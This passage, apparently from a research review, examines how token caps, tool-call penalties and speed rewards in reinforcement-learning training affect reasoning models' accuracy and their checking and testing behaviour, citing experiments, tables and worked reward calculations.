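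Part of the gain at the cap comes from finishing in time. The researchers stopped the original Qwen at 4k tokens and made it answer immediately. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 4.0% to 60.3%, close to the trained model's 67.2%. Guessing would score only about 25%, so in many cases the original model must have had the answer and kept reasoning. On AIME, forcing an answer raised its score only from 0.6% to 9.4%, far below the trained model's 35.9%. Training had therefore taught Qwen both to finish sooner and to solve some contest problems in fewer tokens.

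The losses at 64k were smaller outside mathematics. On GPQA, Qwen scored 9.1 points below the original model after training with the 4k cap and 2.2 points below it after training with the 8k cap. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the losses were 9.0 and 1.0 points. Training with the 8k cap cut average length from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on GPQA and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. Nemotron improved slightly on GPQA. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need shorter reasoning, so the original models sometimes overthink them.

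That explanation fits GPQA better than LiveCodeBench. The original Qwen failed to finish 45% of its programming attempts even at 64k tokens, which made its score artificially low. When the researchers forced it to answer at the limit, it scored 54.3%, about 11 points above the 8k version's 43.4%. The cap saved many tokens, but it reduced the model's ability to use a large budget by more than the one-point difference suggests.

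### Stopping early or losing ability

A capped model might keep all its earlier abilities but stop too soon. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the version of Qwen trained under the 4k cap. They removed its final answer and the marker that ended its reasoning, added the word "Wait", and had it continue. They did this up to four times per response, within a limit of 64k tokens.

The responses grew by roughly 2,600 to 2,700 tokens on average, but accuracy didn't change on AIME, while it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. About half of the model's AIME answers were wrong, so there were many errors for a working recheck to catch. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, rather than only teaching the model to stop early.

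If the model had only been checking less often, adding "Wait" should have restored its accuracy. The AIME result therefore suggests that it lost judgement or ability, the other two possible losses. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that length pressure mainly changes when models use their skills. The partial recovery on LiveCodeBench suggests that at least some of the loss there came from stopping early.

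The test is still an imperfect measure of ability. In the one extended response the paper prints, the model has already found the right answer, 25. After the added "Wait", it repeats the same multiplication, writes "I already did this twice and it's correct", and confirms the result by a slightly different route. A model with a wrong answer may need to abandon its approach, and repeating the same steps won't necessarily make it do that. The original model also spent about 20,000 more tokens per AIME problem than the extended one, so the test restored only a small part of the missing reasoning. The researchers also didn't add "Wait" to the original model's finished answers, which would have shown how many errors an uncapped model repairs under the same treatment.

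Zavidnyi and colleagues measured accuracy, length and truncation. They did not count checks, so the missing tokens could be rechecks, attempts at other solutions, or repetition.

Setlur and colleagues provide some evidence that verification helps a model use extra tokens. They trained Llama3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and it is much better at testing a proposed equation than at finding one. After training with limits of about 500 to 1,000 tokens, it kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many. On multiplication of long numbers, where the original model rarely verified its work, 16 times as many tokens added at most 2 points. When they first fine-tuned the model on solutions with many verification steps, it again gained from extra tokens.

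A simple calculation explains the difference. If each independent attempt fails with probability p and the model always recognises a right answer, the probability that all k attempts fail is p^k. With p at 0.7, the chance of failure is 70% after one attempt and about 17% after five. If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the four extra attempts add nothing, so a longer response is useful only if the model can judge its own attempts. The Countdown result also shows that a model doesn't have to internalise its training cap.

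### Which training choices change the effect

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated Qwen's training with an 8k cap, changing one thing at a time. They also fine-tuned the model on its own solutions, without reinforcement learning. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME with a limit of 8k or 64k tokens during testing. These scores average 16 attempts per problem, so they differ slightly from the ones above.

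| Training | Test limit 8k | Test limit 64k |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| GRPO on DeepScaleR | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| GRPO on GSM8K, an easier set | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| GRPO on Nemotron-RL-Math-v2, a harder set | 43.3 | 54.6 |
| Truncated rollouts left out of the update | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| DAPO-style penalty | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Forced answer at the cap | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Weak pull towards the original model | 47.1 | 56.2 |
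| Strong pull towards the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions | 7.8 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions cut at 4k | 18.5 | 40.4 |

Problem difficulty matters because it determines how often responses hit the cap. Before training, 24% of Qwen's responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, ran past 8k tokens, compared with 79% for DeepScaleR and 99% for the harder set. Training on GSM8K reduced the model's 64k score by only 6.8 points, but it also raised the 8k score much less.

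How truncated rollouts were scored also had a large effect. Leaving them out of the update recovered only about 3 points at 64k, perhaps because the remaining successful rollouts were all still short. In the forced-answer run, the system closed the reasoning at the cap and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer, so a check near the cap no longer put the whole reward at risk. This model kept almost all its accuracy at 64k, but it did not learn to finish within 8k.

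The DAPO-style penalty made the loss at 64k worse. It rose from 0 to its full value over the last 512 tokens, which made it much steeper than the original version's 4,096-token rise. A 500-token check there would reduce the reward by 0.98, nearly the whole value of a right answer. A truncated rollout also scored −1, less than a wrong answer that finished well before the cap. This run is therefore weak evidence about the gentler slope that *DAPO* used.

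The pull towards the original model is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original's. The strong version was ten times as strong as the weak one. It recovered most of the lost accuracy at 64k but lowered accuracy at 8k by 18 points. Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried a change from Dr. GRPO that removes a bias towards short correct answers, which comes from how GRPO averages over tokens. The change made almost no difference.

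The two fine-tuning runs help separate the effect of short reasoning from the effect of interrupted reasoning. Both used solutions of about 4k tokens or less that ended in a right answer. One run used solutions the model had finished on its own. For the other, the researchers cut off longer solutions, forced an answer, and kept only the examples where that answer was right. Training on the cut-off solutions reduced accuracy at 64k tokens from 78.8% to 40.4%, a larger drop than in any of the reinforcement learning runs, while training on the naturally short ones did not reduce it.

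How the researchers selected the cut examples may explain some of this. In every example, the model stops reasoning partway and is still right, because they discarded the cases in which the missing steps would have mattered. Rewarding only short successes under a cap creates a similar bias.

No run combined the full gain at 8k with the original model's accuracy at 64k. All the models were small, so larger ones may behave differently, and the table covers only one training run for each change. Setlur and colleagues offer a partial solution by matching the cap to the problems. At each stage, they choose the smallest cap that lets the model finish most responses and still improve when it gets more tokens. With training caps of up to 16k, their version of Qwen3-1.7B kept improving up to 32k.

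### Can better optimisation recover the accuracy?

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about caps. They call truncation the simplest length penalty and attribute the usual loss of accuracy to how developers update the model. ThinkPrune, another method for shortening reasoning, also trains under a cap. Liu and colleagues applied a 4,000-token limit to DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model trained to imitate the larger R1, and identified three problems.

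The first is noise. Before training, the average variance of advantages among 16 rollouts for the same question was 0.29 with a 16,000-token cap and 0.40 with a 4,000-token cap. Batch-wide division stopped the steady fall in accuracy seen with GRPO. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at roughly the same length.

Liu and colleagues then looked at clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Under a common setting, *DAPO* explains, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the rule stops pushing it higher. The tokens that most often hit this upper limit included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Training could therefore only slowly make these words more likely, even when the checks they introduced led to right answers. The team raised the upper limit, as *DAPO* had done.

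Their last change was to discard prompts whose rollouts all scored zero or all scored one. Without this filter, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap, because easy prompts dominated the later stages of training. When the filter was added, responses first became shorter and then grew again as harder problems entered the training batches. The complete method, DLER, shortened responses by more than 70% without reducing accuracy. A variant that tightened the cap on questions the model already answered reliably cut the 7B model's responses by a further 11%.

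These results show that a model trained with a cap can be at least as accurate as it was before training. The cap itself may still have lowered accuracy, since DeepSeek-R1-7B had not previously been through reinforcement learning and may have gained enough from it to hide a loss. A run with the same improvements and a much larger cap would help to settle this. Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't try batch-wide division or discard uninformative prompts, so their ablations don't rule out DLER's explanation. The regrowth in length suggests that some suppressed reasoning came back once training included harder problems, but Liu and colleagues didn't report how much of it was checking.

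### Larger caps and unfamiliar problems

A small cap can look sufficient when a model is tested on familiar problems. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the roots of polynomials under caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They tested the resulting models on new polynomial problems and on an unfamiliar task, evaluating expressions with several arithmetic operations. Accuracy on polynomials peaked with a 256-token cap and fell slightly with larger ones, while accuracy on the unfamiliar task kept rising up to 4,096. The pattern remained when every model was allowed 4,096 tokens during testing, so the difference came from training.

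Under the two smallest caps, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose just as responses suddenly shortened. The models had begun to answer with little working. Xue and colleagues print three responses to the same problem, which asks for the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 and then a number derived from it. The model trained with a 128-token cap gives only the final answer. The model trained with a 256-token cap lists the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, then calls −2 the smallest. The actual roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, so its answer is right but its working is wrong. Substituting −4 into the equation would have exposed the mistake.

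The model trained with a 4,096-token cap lists possible roots and substitutes them until it finds that −2 works. It wrongly rejects −1, which it later finds to be a root, but this doesn't affect the answer. All three responses earn full reward. The experiment used one small model and two narrow tasks, and three responses can't establish how often each model checked its work. But they do show how a cap can favour a shortcut that accuracy on familiar problems won't reveal.

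Xue and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They describe a model's solution as a combination of a general procedure, which improves with more steps, and a shortcut, which fits the training problems but fails elsewhere. Extra steps add little on familiar problems if the shortcut already fits them well. They can still help on unfamiliar problems, provided training penalises the shortcut more than the general procedure.

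In *Athena-Brain Technical Report*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared token caps for training Athena-Brain-8B, a model for controlling robots. They trained the same starting model under caps of 4k, 8k and 16k tokens, with an additional reward for reaching right answers in fewer tokens. After 40 steps, the 4k cap had substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning, while the 16k cap had improved it with only a moderate increase in length. They chose 16k, and did not go higher because they expected a very large cap to weaken the reward for brevity. Since every run included that reward, the comparison shows the effect of tightening a cap on a model already rewarded for brevity.

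In a later stage of the same project, the team trained the model on tasks in a simulated museum and supermarket and compared two rules for ending rollouts after errors. One ended a rollout after any tool error, and the other only when the model's command had the wrong format. The more lenient rule led to better final scores in three of four comparisons. In the best case, it raised the overall score from 0.561 to 0.600, although the model had completed slightly more tasks during training under the stricter rule. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to rollouts in which the model makes a mistake and recovers, and training can reward a recovery only if the rollout lasts long enough to include it.

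## What happens to tool calls and tests when each one costs something?

An external check, such as a test run, can reveal a mistake that rereading would only repeat, so training that discourages tool calls can take away evidence that the model has no other way to get. Internal and external checks also have different costs. Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands, has just fixed a bug. It writes 100 tokens per second and has three ways to check the fix, with these illustrative costs:

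| Check | Tokens written | Tool calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread its reasoning | 500 | 0 | 5 seconds |
| Run the one relevant test file | 50 | 1 | 1 minute |
| Run the full test suite | 50 | 1 | 8 minutes |

A length penalty that counts only the model's own text penalizes rereading the most. A penalty per tool call applies equally to the two test runs and not at all to rereading. A time penalty is 96 times as large for the full suite as for rereading. In principle, a length penalty could therefore push an agent from rereading towards testing, and a reward for speed could push it back.

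### A charge on each call

OTC (short for "optimal tool calls") is a 2025 training method that multiplies the reward for a right answer by an efficiency score. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes its aim as removing redundant calls without losing correct answers. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, use a version of this score. Let m be the number of calls in a rollout, and n the fewest calls in any right rollout for the same prompt. The score is:

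- cos(mπ ÷ (2m + 5)) when n is 0
- sin(mπ ÷ (m + n)) when n is 1 or more
- 1 when no rollout is right

The 5 is the maximum number of calls. A right rollout that matches the lowest count keeps its whole reward, and extra calls reduce it as follows:

| Fewest calls in a right rollout | Score with one extra call | Score with two extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

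An extra call therefore reduces the reward much less on tasks that already need several. Suppose the check from earlier sections, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93.1%, takes one tool call. If another rollout has succeeded without any calls, the check lowers the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.84 (0.931 accuracy × a penalty factor of 0.90). When only half of first answers are right, the same check raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.63. The check leaves the expected reward unchanged when about 77% of first answers are right.

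OTC takes its standard, the lowest count, from the model's own rollouts, so it can start the same kind of race as a relative length penalty. Suppose fixing a bug takes one call for the edit and one for the test. If all eight rollouts test, each has an expected reward of 0.931. If one skips the test, it is still right 90% of the time, and when it is right, the standard drops to one call. Its expected reward is 0.90, while the other seven drop to about 0.82. Training then favours skipping, and once every rollout skips, they all get 0.90 instead of 0.931. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the same general criticism, that OTC's standard drifts as the model changes.

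This calculation leaves out repairs. A test that finds a bug leads to another edit and probably another test, so the rollouts with corrective checks make the most calls and get the lowest scores. Zhou and colleagues also use GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so on tasks the model always solves, even the 3% loss in the table's last row can produce a large advantage for skipping the extra call.

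*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) avoids the race by setting a budget from a reference solution:

penalty = α × (calls − budget) ÷ budget

The penalty applies only to calls beyond the budget, which grows with the number of calls in the reference solution and includes some slack. With a budget of six, the first six calls carry no penalty and the seventh reduces the reward by α ÷ 6. A test run that fits within the slack isn't penalized, regardless of the other rollouts. But the developer needs a reference solution for every task and has to leave enough slack for checks that the reference solution didn't need. The reward also increases when the model's calls match the reference calls, so without a penalty, the model could raise its reward by making many extra calls, some of which might match.

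### Limits on turns and running time

Hard limits on tools, like token caps, carry no penalty until the model reaches them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) allows six turns per rollout in training, where a turn is one stretch of the model's output between tool results. It also stops any program after three seconds. A model that uses its last turn to answer has at most five turns for running code, and every retry after a typo uses one of them. A brute-force check that needs ten seconds never returns a result, so the model can't learn from training that such a check is useful.

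*AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts how strongly it discourages tool use based on the problem's difficulty. In some experiments, it allows only one tool call per problem to keep training stable. A model under that limit can't compute an answer with one program and then test it with another, so it has to do both in the same program or check the answer by reasoning.

### A reward for finishing early

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes a reward for the time an agent takes:

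speed reward = h(completion time ÷ baseline time)

The function h falls as the ratio rises, so a faster rollout earns more. The full reward is:

reward = α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward

The process reward covers intermediate behaviour and penalises faults such as badly formatted tool calls. The report does not specify h, β or how the baseline time is chosen. MiniMax's *Forge*, a post about the training system, explains that agents trained only for correctness can be "correct but slow in practice". MiniMax wanted to encourage agents to run tools in parallel, since completion time includes waiting for tools as well as generating text.

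For example, suppose the baseline is 20 minutes, the agent finishes its fix after 16, and the full test suite takes another 8. Let h be 1 minus the ratio, and let β be 0.1. Running the suite raises the ratio from 0.8 to 1.2, which lowers the reward by 0.04. If running it raises the chance of a correct fix from 90% to 93.1%, the expected reward gains only 0.031, so the agent should submit without testing. On a harder bug, where testing raises the chance from 50% to 69.5%, the gain is 0.195, so the agent should run the suite.

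Running the one-minute test file lowers the reward by only 0.005. Even on the easier bug, it is worth running if it provides about a sixth of the suite's benefit. A time reward can therefore train an agent to choose tests carefully, if training includes enough cases where the narrow test misses something the full suite would have caught.

Parallel tool use helps less with the final test than with most other work. An agent can read five files at once, or run an early test while it reads. But a test of the finished code has to wait for the last edit, and the agent may have nothing else useful to do while it runs. The agent can save time by splitting the suite across several processes, if the project allows it, or by skipping the test.

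MiniMax's training tasks give the agent a reason to test broadly. On bug fixes, the performance reward depends both on the tests the fix should make pass and on tests that passed before, so breaking something else lowers the agent's reward. MiniMax's published formula for the advantage subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small β remains small even when every rollout succeeds.

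MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model took an average of 22.8 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, compared with 31.3 minutes for the earlier M2.1. The company calls this 37% faster, meaning that the agent completes 37% more tasks in the same time. The time per task fell by 27%, while the number of tokens fell by only about 5%, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million.

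Most of the saving must therefore have come from something other than shorter output. MiniMax credits improvements such as parallel tool calling. It doesn't report results for a version of M2.5 trained without the time reward, or how often either model ran tests. The saving could have come entirely from better scheduling, which wouldn't reduce the evidence the model gathers, or partly from running fewer tests.

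### Successful calls in failed rollouts

A model can learn to avoid useful tool calls even when the reward doesn't penalize them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, published in November 2026, identifies the way GRPO assigns credit as one cause. Suppose an agent runs a program, finds a crash, fixes it and gets the right output, then misreads that output in its final answer. The rollout fails, so training discourages all of its tokens, including the ones used to find and fix the crash.

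Successful rollouts have the opposite effect, but the net effect may not favor calls even when most rollouts succeed. The paper studies a multi-turn version of GRPO that copies each rollout's reward once for every turn, then calculates the average and standard deviation over all the turns. In the following group, three of four rollouts succeed. Tool tokens are the tokens the model writes to make a call.

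| Rollouts | Turns in each | Tool tokens per turn | Advantage | Tool tokens × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 2 | 20 | +0.816 | +98 |
| One wrong | 4 | 40 | −1.225 | −196 |

The group has ten turns, six of which have a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The three correct rollouts contain 120 tool tokens in total, and the incorrect one contains 160. The advantages on these tokens sum to about −98, even though three quarters of the rollouts succeeded.

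The paper proves that the sum is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn than right ones. This holds because the advantages always add to zero over turns. Here, the right rollouts contribute 6 × 0.816 and the wrong one contributes 4 × −1.225. If every turn had 20 tool tokens, the sum for tool tokens would also be zero. The success rate affects the size of the sum but can't change its sign.

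In ordinary GRPO, the advantages sum to zero across rollouts instead of turns, so the same algebra compares tool tokens per rollout. The sum can then be negative just because a failed rollout is longer. Even with 20 tool tokens in every turn, the wrong rollout would have 80 and each right one 40, which would make the sum negative.

Even when the sum is negative, training still reinforces the calls in correct rollouts, so not every call becomes less likely. Training should discourage some calls in a failed rollout. But if something other than the calls caused the failure, it teaches the model to avoid calls that worked.

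Two further effects can make the sum more negative. The first comes from averaging the update over tokens, which gives long rollouts more weight. Suppose each right rollout in the example has 400 tokens and the wrong one has 1,600, so that tool tokens make up a tenth of every rollout. The credit for tool tokens would be positive if each rollout had equal weight, but averaging over tokens makes it negative. In the paper's measurements, length weighting caused this reversal in 73.6% of batches.

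The other effect comes from retries. Models were more likely to call a tool on the next turn after a failed call than after a successful one, and wrong rollouts contained more retries in all four models tested. Each retry adds tool tokens to a rollout that is already likely to fail. A model that detects an error and retries can therefore lose more reward than one that stops, even when the retry works.

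To measure the damage, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems with code execution. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The sum for tool tokens was negative in most batches. The model kept using tools about as often, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully. Of the three possible losses described earlier, this was mainly a loss of skill, which counting tool calls would not have revealed.

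The researchers' fix, called TACA, has three parts. The first applies when the average advantage of tool tokens is negative, and adds the same amount to each token's advantage to raise the average to zero. In the example, adding 0.35 gives tool tokens +1.17 in right rollouts and −0.87 in the wrong one. Training still reinforces the calls that led to right answers, but no longer discourages calls overall. The second part compares the rewards of rollouts that used a tool with the rewards of those that answered the same problem directly, and adjusts the advantage at the point where the model chose whether to use a tool. The third stores calls from right rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them.

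| Model or task | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six math benchmarks | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, six math benchmarks | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six math benchmarks | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, six math benchmarks | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming, unit-test score | 42.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, online shopping, success rate | 56.8% | 67.2% |

Removing any one part from the 1.5B model lowered its average math accuracy by about 3 points. That supports the explanation, because the first part only cancels negative credit. ReTool, an earlier method, failed differently in the same comparison. Its accuracy rose during training while the model increasingly answered without tools, and it reached 28.6% on the math benchmarks. These are small models, and most of their calls probably do calculations instead of checking finished work. The algebra is the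 same for both kinds of call, though, and an agent is especially likely to check repeatedly on tasks it goes on to fail.

### When fewer calls help

Penalizing tool calls can also improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained models to decide whether the tables and figures in a scientific paper support a claim. The models could call tools that return one row or column of a table, turn a chart into text, or enlarge part of an image. The researchers tested the efficiency score by training Qwen3.5-4B with and without it, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged.

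| | Without efficiency score | With efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SciVer | 76.96% | 81.20% |
| Accuracy on MuSciClaims | 73.47% | 78.61% |
| Tool calls per example | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Average response, in tokens | 2,760 | 1,362 |

Accuracy rose by 4.24 and 5.14 points while tool calls fell by about 30%. One likely reason is that many of the original calls were unhelpful. Before training, access to the tools lowered SciVer accuracy for four of the five models studied, including Qwen3.5-9B, which fell from 74.8% to 66.8%. After training, the 4B model chose its calls better. In 300 sampled examples, its reasoning or tool results contained the needed evidence 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the untrained model with the same tools.

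The penalty was also fairly small. These are yes-or-no questions, so a rollout that guesses without a tool will be right about half the time, and will often set the baseline at zero calls. A single call then reduces the reward by 10%, but it is still worth making if it raises accuracy from 50% to more than about 56%. Training could therefore remove calls that barely improve accuracy while still rewarding those that improve it more.

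Some of the gain may also have come from shorter responses, because more of them could finish within the limit of 4,096 tokens used in training. Without the efficiency score, the average response in testing was already 2,760 tokens. The comparison covers one small model, and the calls fetch evidence for a first answer, so we can infer little from it about tests that an agent runs after finishing its work.

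*AdaTIR* reports the opposite result for OTC on math, where it consistently lost accuracy, including a 14.2% drop in exact-match score in one case. *AdaTIR*'s own method, tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B, made 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline on AIME 2024 and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the OTC runs allowed up to three calls per problem and the *AdaTIR* runs allowed one. The tasks may explain part of the difference from *ToolSciVer*. A program that does a long calculation correctly is harder to replace with reasoning than a tool that enlarges a figure the model can already see.

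Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that uniform penalties can produce models that avoid tools even when they need them. The risk is greatest when only a few rollouts in a group succeed, which often happens early in training. If those few used tools, a strong penalty reduces the reward for the only examples of how to solve the problem. Once the model stops sampling such rollouts, training can no longer reinforce them.

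This argument is plausible, but Chen and colleagues don't test it directly, because their main comparison doesn't include OTC. It also applies more strongly to a fixed penalty per call than to OTC. If only one rollout in a group succeeds, OTC uses that rollout's number of calls as the standard, so the rollout keeps its full reward. The penalty starts when a second rollout succeeds with a different number of calls. *CARE-PO* nonetheless mentions models that cut calls indiscriminately. Other researchers have tried to counter this problem by rewarding individual calls.

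Chen and colleagues' alternative, EAPO, forbids tools in at least two of every 16 rollouts, to find out whether the model can solve the problem without them. It then reduces the penalty on hard problems by multiplying the reward by:

d + (1 − d) × efficiency

Here d is the share of rollouts that are wrong, and efficiency falls from 1 as a rollout makes more calls than the correct rollout with the fewest calls. If an extra call lowers efficiency to 0.8, it reduces the reward by 17.5% when 14 of 16 rollouts are correct, and by 2.5% when only two are.

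On Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO improved on ordinary GRPO in both kinds of task that the researchers tested:

| Task | Method | Average score | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GRPO | 60.2 | 0.96 |
| Math | EAPO | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Questions that need searches | GRPO | 46.8 | 2.87 |
| Questions that need searches | EAPO | 51.6 | 2.08 |

The entire reduction in tool calls came from searches, while calls on math problems rose slightly. A selective penalty should have roughly this effect if the GRPO model was searching too much but running about the right number of programs. EAPO also changes how strongly training reinforces tokens the model was uncertain about, so the difficulty-based penalty may not account for the whole gain.

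### Which test runs are wasted

For coding agents, the possible saving depends on how many test runs provide no new information. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified tasks by Anthropic's Claude Code and three versions of Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler open-source agent. They counted a test run as wasted if the agent later reran the same tests without having changed its fix in between. The last run in each such series didn't count, because it might have informed the agent's next decision.

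By this measure, between 49.67% and 83.00% of tasks contained at least one wasted run, depending on the agent. But these runs accounted for at most 5.39% of the average task's cost, while rereading code that the agent had already retrieved accounted for up to 11.41%. A penalty on all tool calls would therefore discourage every test run in order to remove a fairly small amount of waste.

The reasons for the reruns also suggest that a penalty on test runs may be the wrong remedy. Some agents didn't know how to start a project's tests. In one Django task, Claude Code ran the same test the same way eight times and got the same module error each time. Other agents had cut off or failed to capture the output and needed to run the tests again to see it. In both cases, the agent still lacked the evidence it wanted, and running fewer tests would not have supplied it. Still other reruns came from agents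 that were stuck and kept reconsidering the same diagnosis.

Hu and colleagues wrote seven general instructions for the agents, including to learn how a project runs its tests, save the output, and rerun tests only after a change or when new evidence justified it. On 200 new tasks, Mini-SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made 38.57% fewer wasted test runs, and its total cost fell by 41.73%. It solved 73.0% of the tasks, compared with 72.5% before. Most of the saving must have come from the other instructions, since wasted test runs were a small part of the cost.

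Results for Claude Code were weaker. Its cost on the same tasks fell by 13.94%, but its wasted runs fell by less than 5%, and the share of tasks it solved dropped from 75.0% to 73.5%. On 100 harder tasks, its wasted test runs increased by 45.68%. Claude Code already had the least waste overall, so it had less to gain from the instructions.

These experiments changed the instructions given to already trained agents, not how the agents were trained. A direct test of training's effect would train the same coding agent with and without a cost penalty, then count the test runs between its last edit and its submission. Neither Hu and colleagues nor MiniMax made that comparison, so their results don't show whether coding agents trained with a cost penalty run fewer tests before submitting.

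### Where to spend a check

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent needs to check every step. In the first experiments, MiniMax-M2.7 proposed up to five next actions, such as edits or commands, and then acted as a verifier to choose among them. Another model labelled the phase of work so that the checks could be limited to one phase at a time. The table gives results on all 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, with cost relative to an agent without these checks.

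| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the bug | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the 4% of steps in the closing phase worked as well as checking every step, at little more than half the total cost. The cost figures for single phases exclude the cost of running the model that labelled the phases. The scores of 76.6% and 76.0% differ by only three tasks, and each result with checks comes from a single run. Without checks, results varied by about 1.4 points from run to run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking every step is unnecessary, but only weak evidence that the closing phase is the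 best place to check.

These checks compare possible actions before the agent takes one, whereas a test run examines the result of an action. The finding still matters for rewards on speed, because an agent decides in its final steps whether to submit its work or test it again. Time pressure is likely to discourage checking in those steps, where it added the least overhead in this experiment.

Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when an action needed checking and to choose among the alternatives. Their best version checked 3.43% of steps. Averaged over repeated runs, it raised the share of tasks solved from 75.47% to 77.20% and increased cost by 9%. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the share from 72.60% to 74.27% and increased cost by 13%.

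More checking sometimes made the agent worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 72.28% when another version of the small verifier checked about one step in 200, but only 67.16% when it checked every step. Without the verifier, the agent solved 68.48%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier was trained on actions that differed clearly, while the alternatives it compared in use often differed only in small details. It could detect bad actions well enough to trigger an intervention, but was less reliable at choosing between two similar actions.

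## How much of the checking that models do is useful?

Most checks in a chain of thought confirm what the model has already written. On mathematics problems, more than 90% of rechecks leave the answer unchanged. That percentage doesn't measure how many errors the checks catch, because a recheck can only correct a wrong answer and most first answers are right. Some researchers nevertheless conclude from it that models check far too much.

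### Rechecking a finished answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models do after they first write an answer. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and the researchers counted the text between one such line and the next as a reflection. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked answers and judged about 94% correct.

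More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure includes checks that reconfirm right answers and checks that reconfirm wrong ones. The only downside of reconfirming a right answer is the extra tokens. A check that reconfirms a wrong answer has failed, which is a sign of poor checking rather than too much checking.

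### Rechecking in the middle of a solution

Kang and colleagues count only the checks that come after a model's first answer. If a model fixes a mistake on line 30 and gives its first answer on line 60, the fix appears in their data only as a correct first answer.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined these earlier checks by having GPT-5 label each step in four models' reasoning on four sets of mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. In the small model Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result.

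That leaves 5% to 15% of rechecks that may have found an error. This is a higher rate than Kang and colleagues found after the first answer, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different labels. At that rate, a solution with 20 rechecks would contain one to three corrections. Some of those errors might not have affected the final answer, and the model might have caught others later.

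### When is an answer settled?

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* estimates that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the model first reaches its final answer. The share spent purely on rechecking is probably lower. The researchers forced the model to give a trial answer after each step, and a forced answer can match the final one before the model has written any answer of its own. The tokens that follow may therefore include part of the original working. The model may also abandon that answer and return to it later. On a four-choice question, a forced answer can match by luck.

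The same paper shows how misleading an apparently settled answer can be. The researchers worked out where two simple stopping rules would have ended complete chains of thought. One rule stops the chain when the model's confidence in its trial answer passes 95%, and the other after three identical trial answers in a row.

| Stopping rule | Stops at a wrong answer | Wrong stops where the full reasoning ended right |
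|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 95% | 44% | 42% |
| Three identical answers | 64% | 55% |

Multiplying the columns suggests that roughly a fifth of the confidence-based stops, and a third of the others, would have kept the model from reaching a right answer. A model can repeat the same wrong answer for several steps while it is still working towards the right one.

### Reasoning that spoils a right answer

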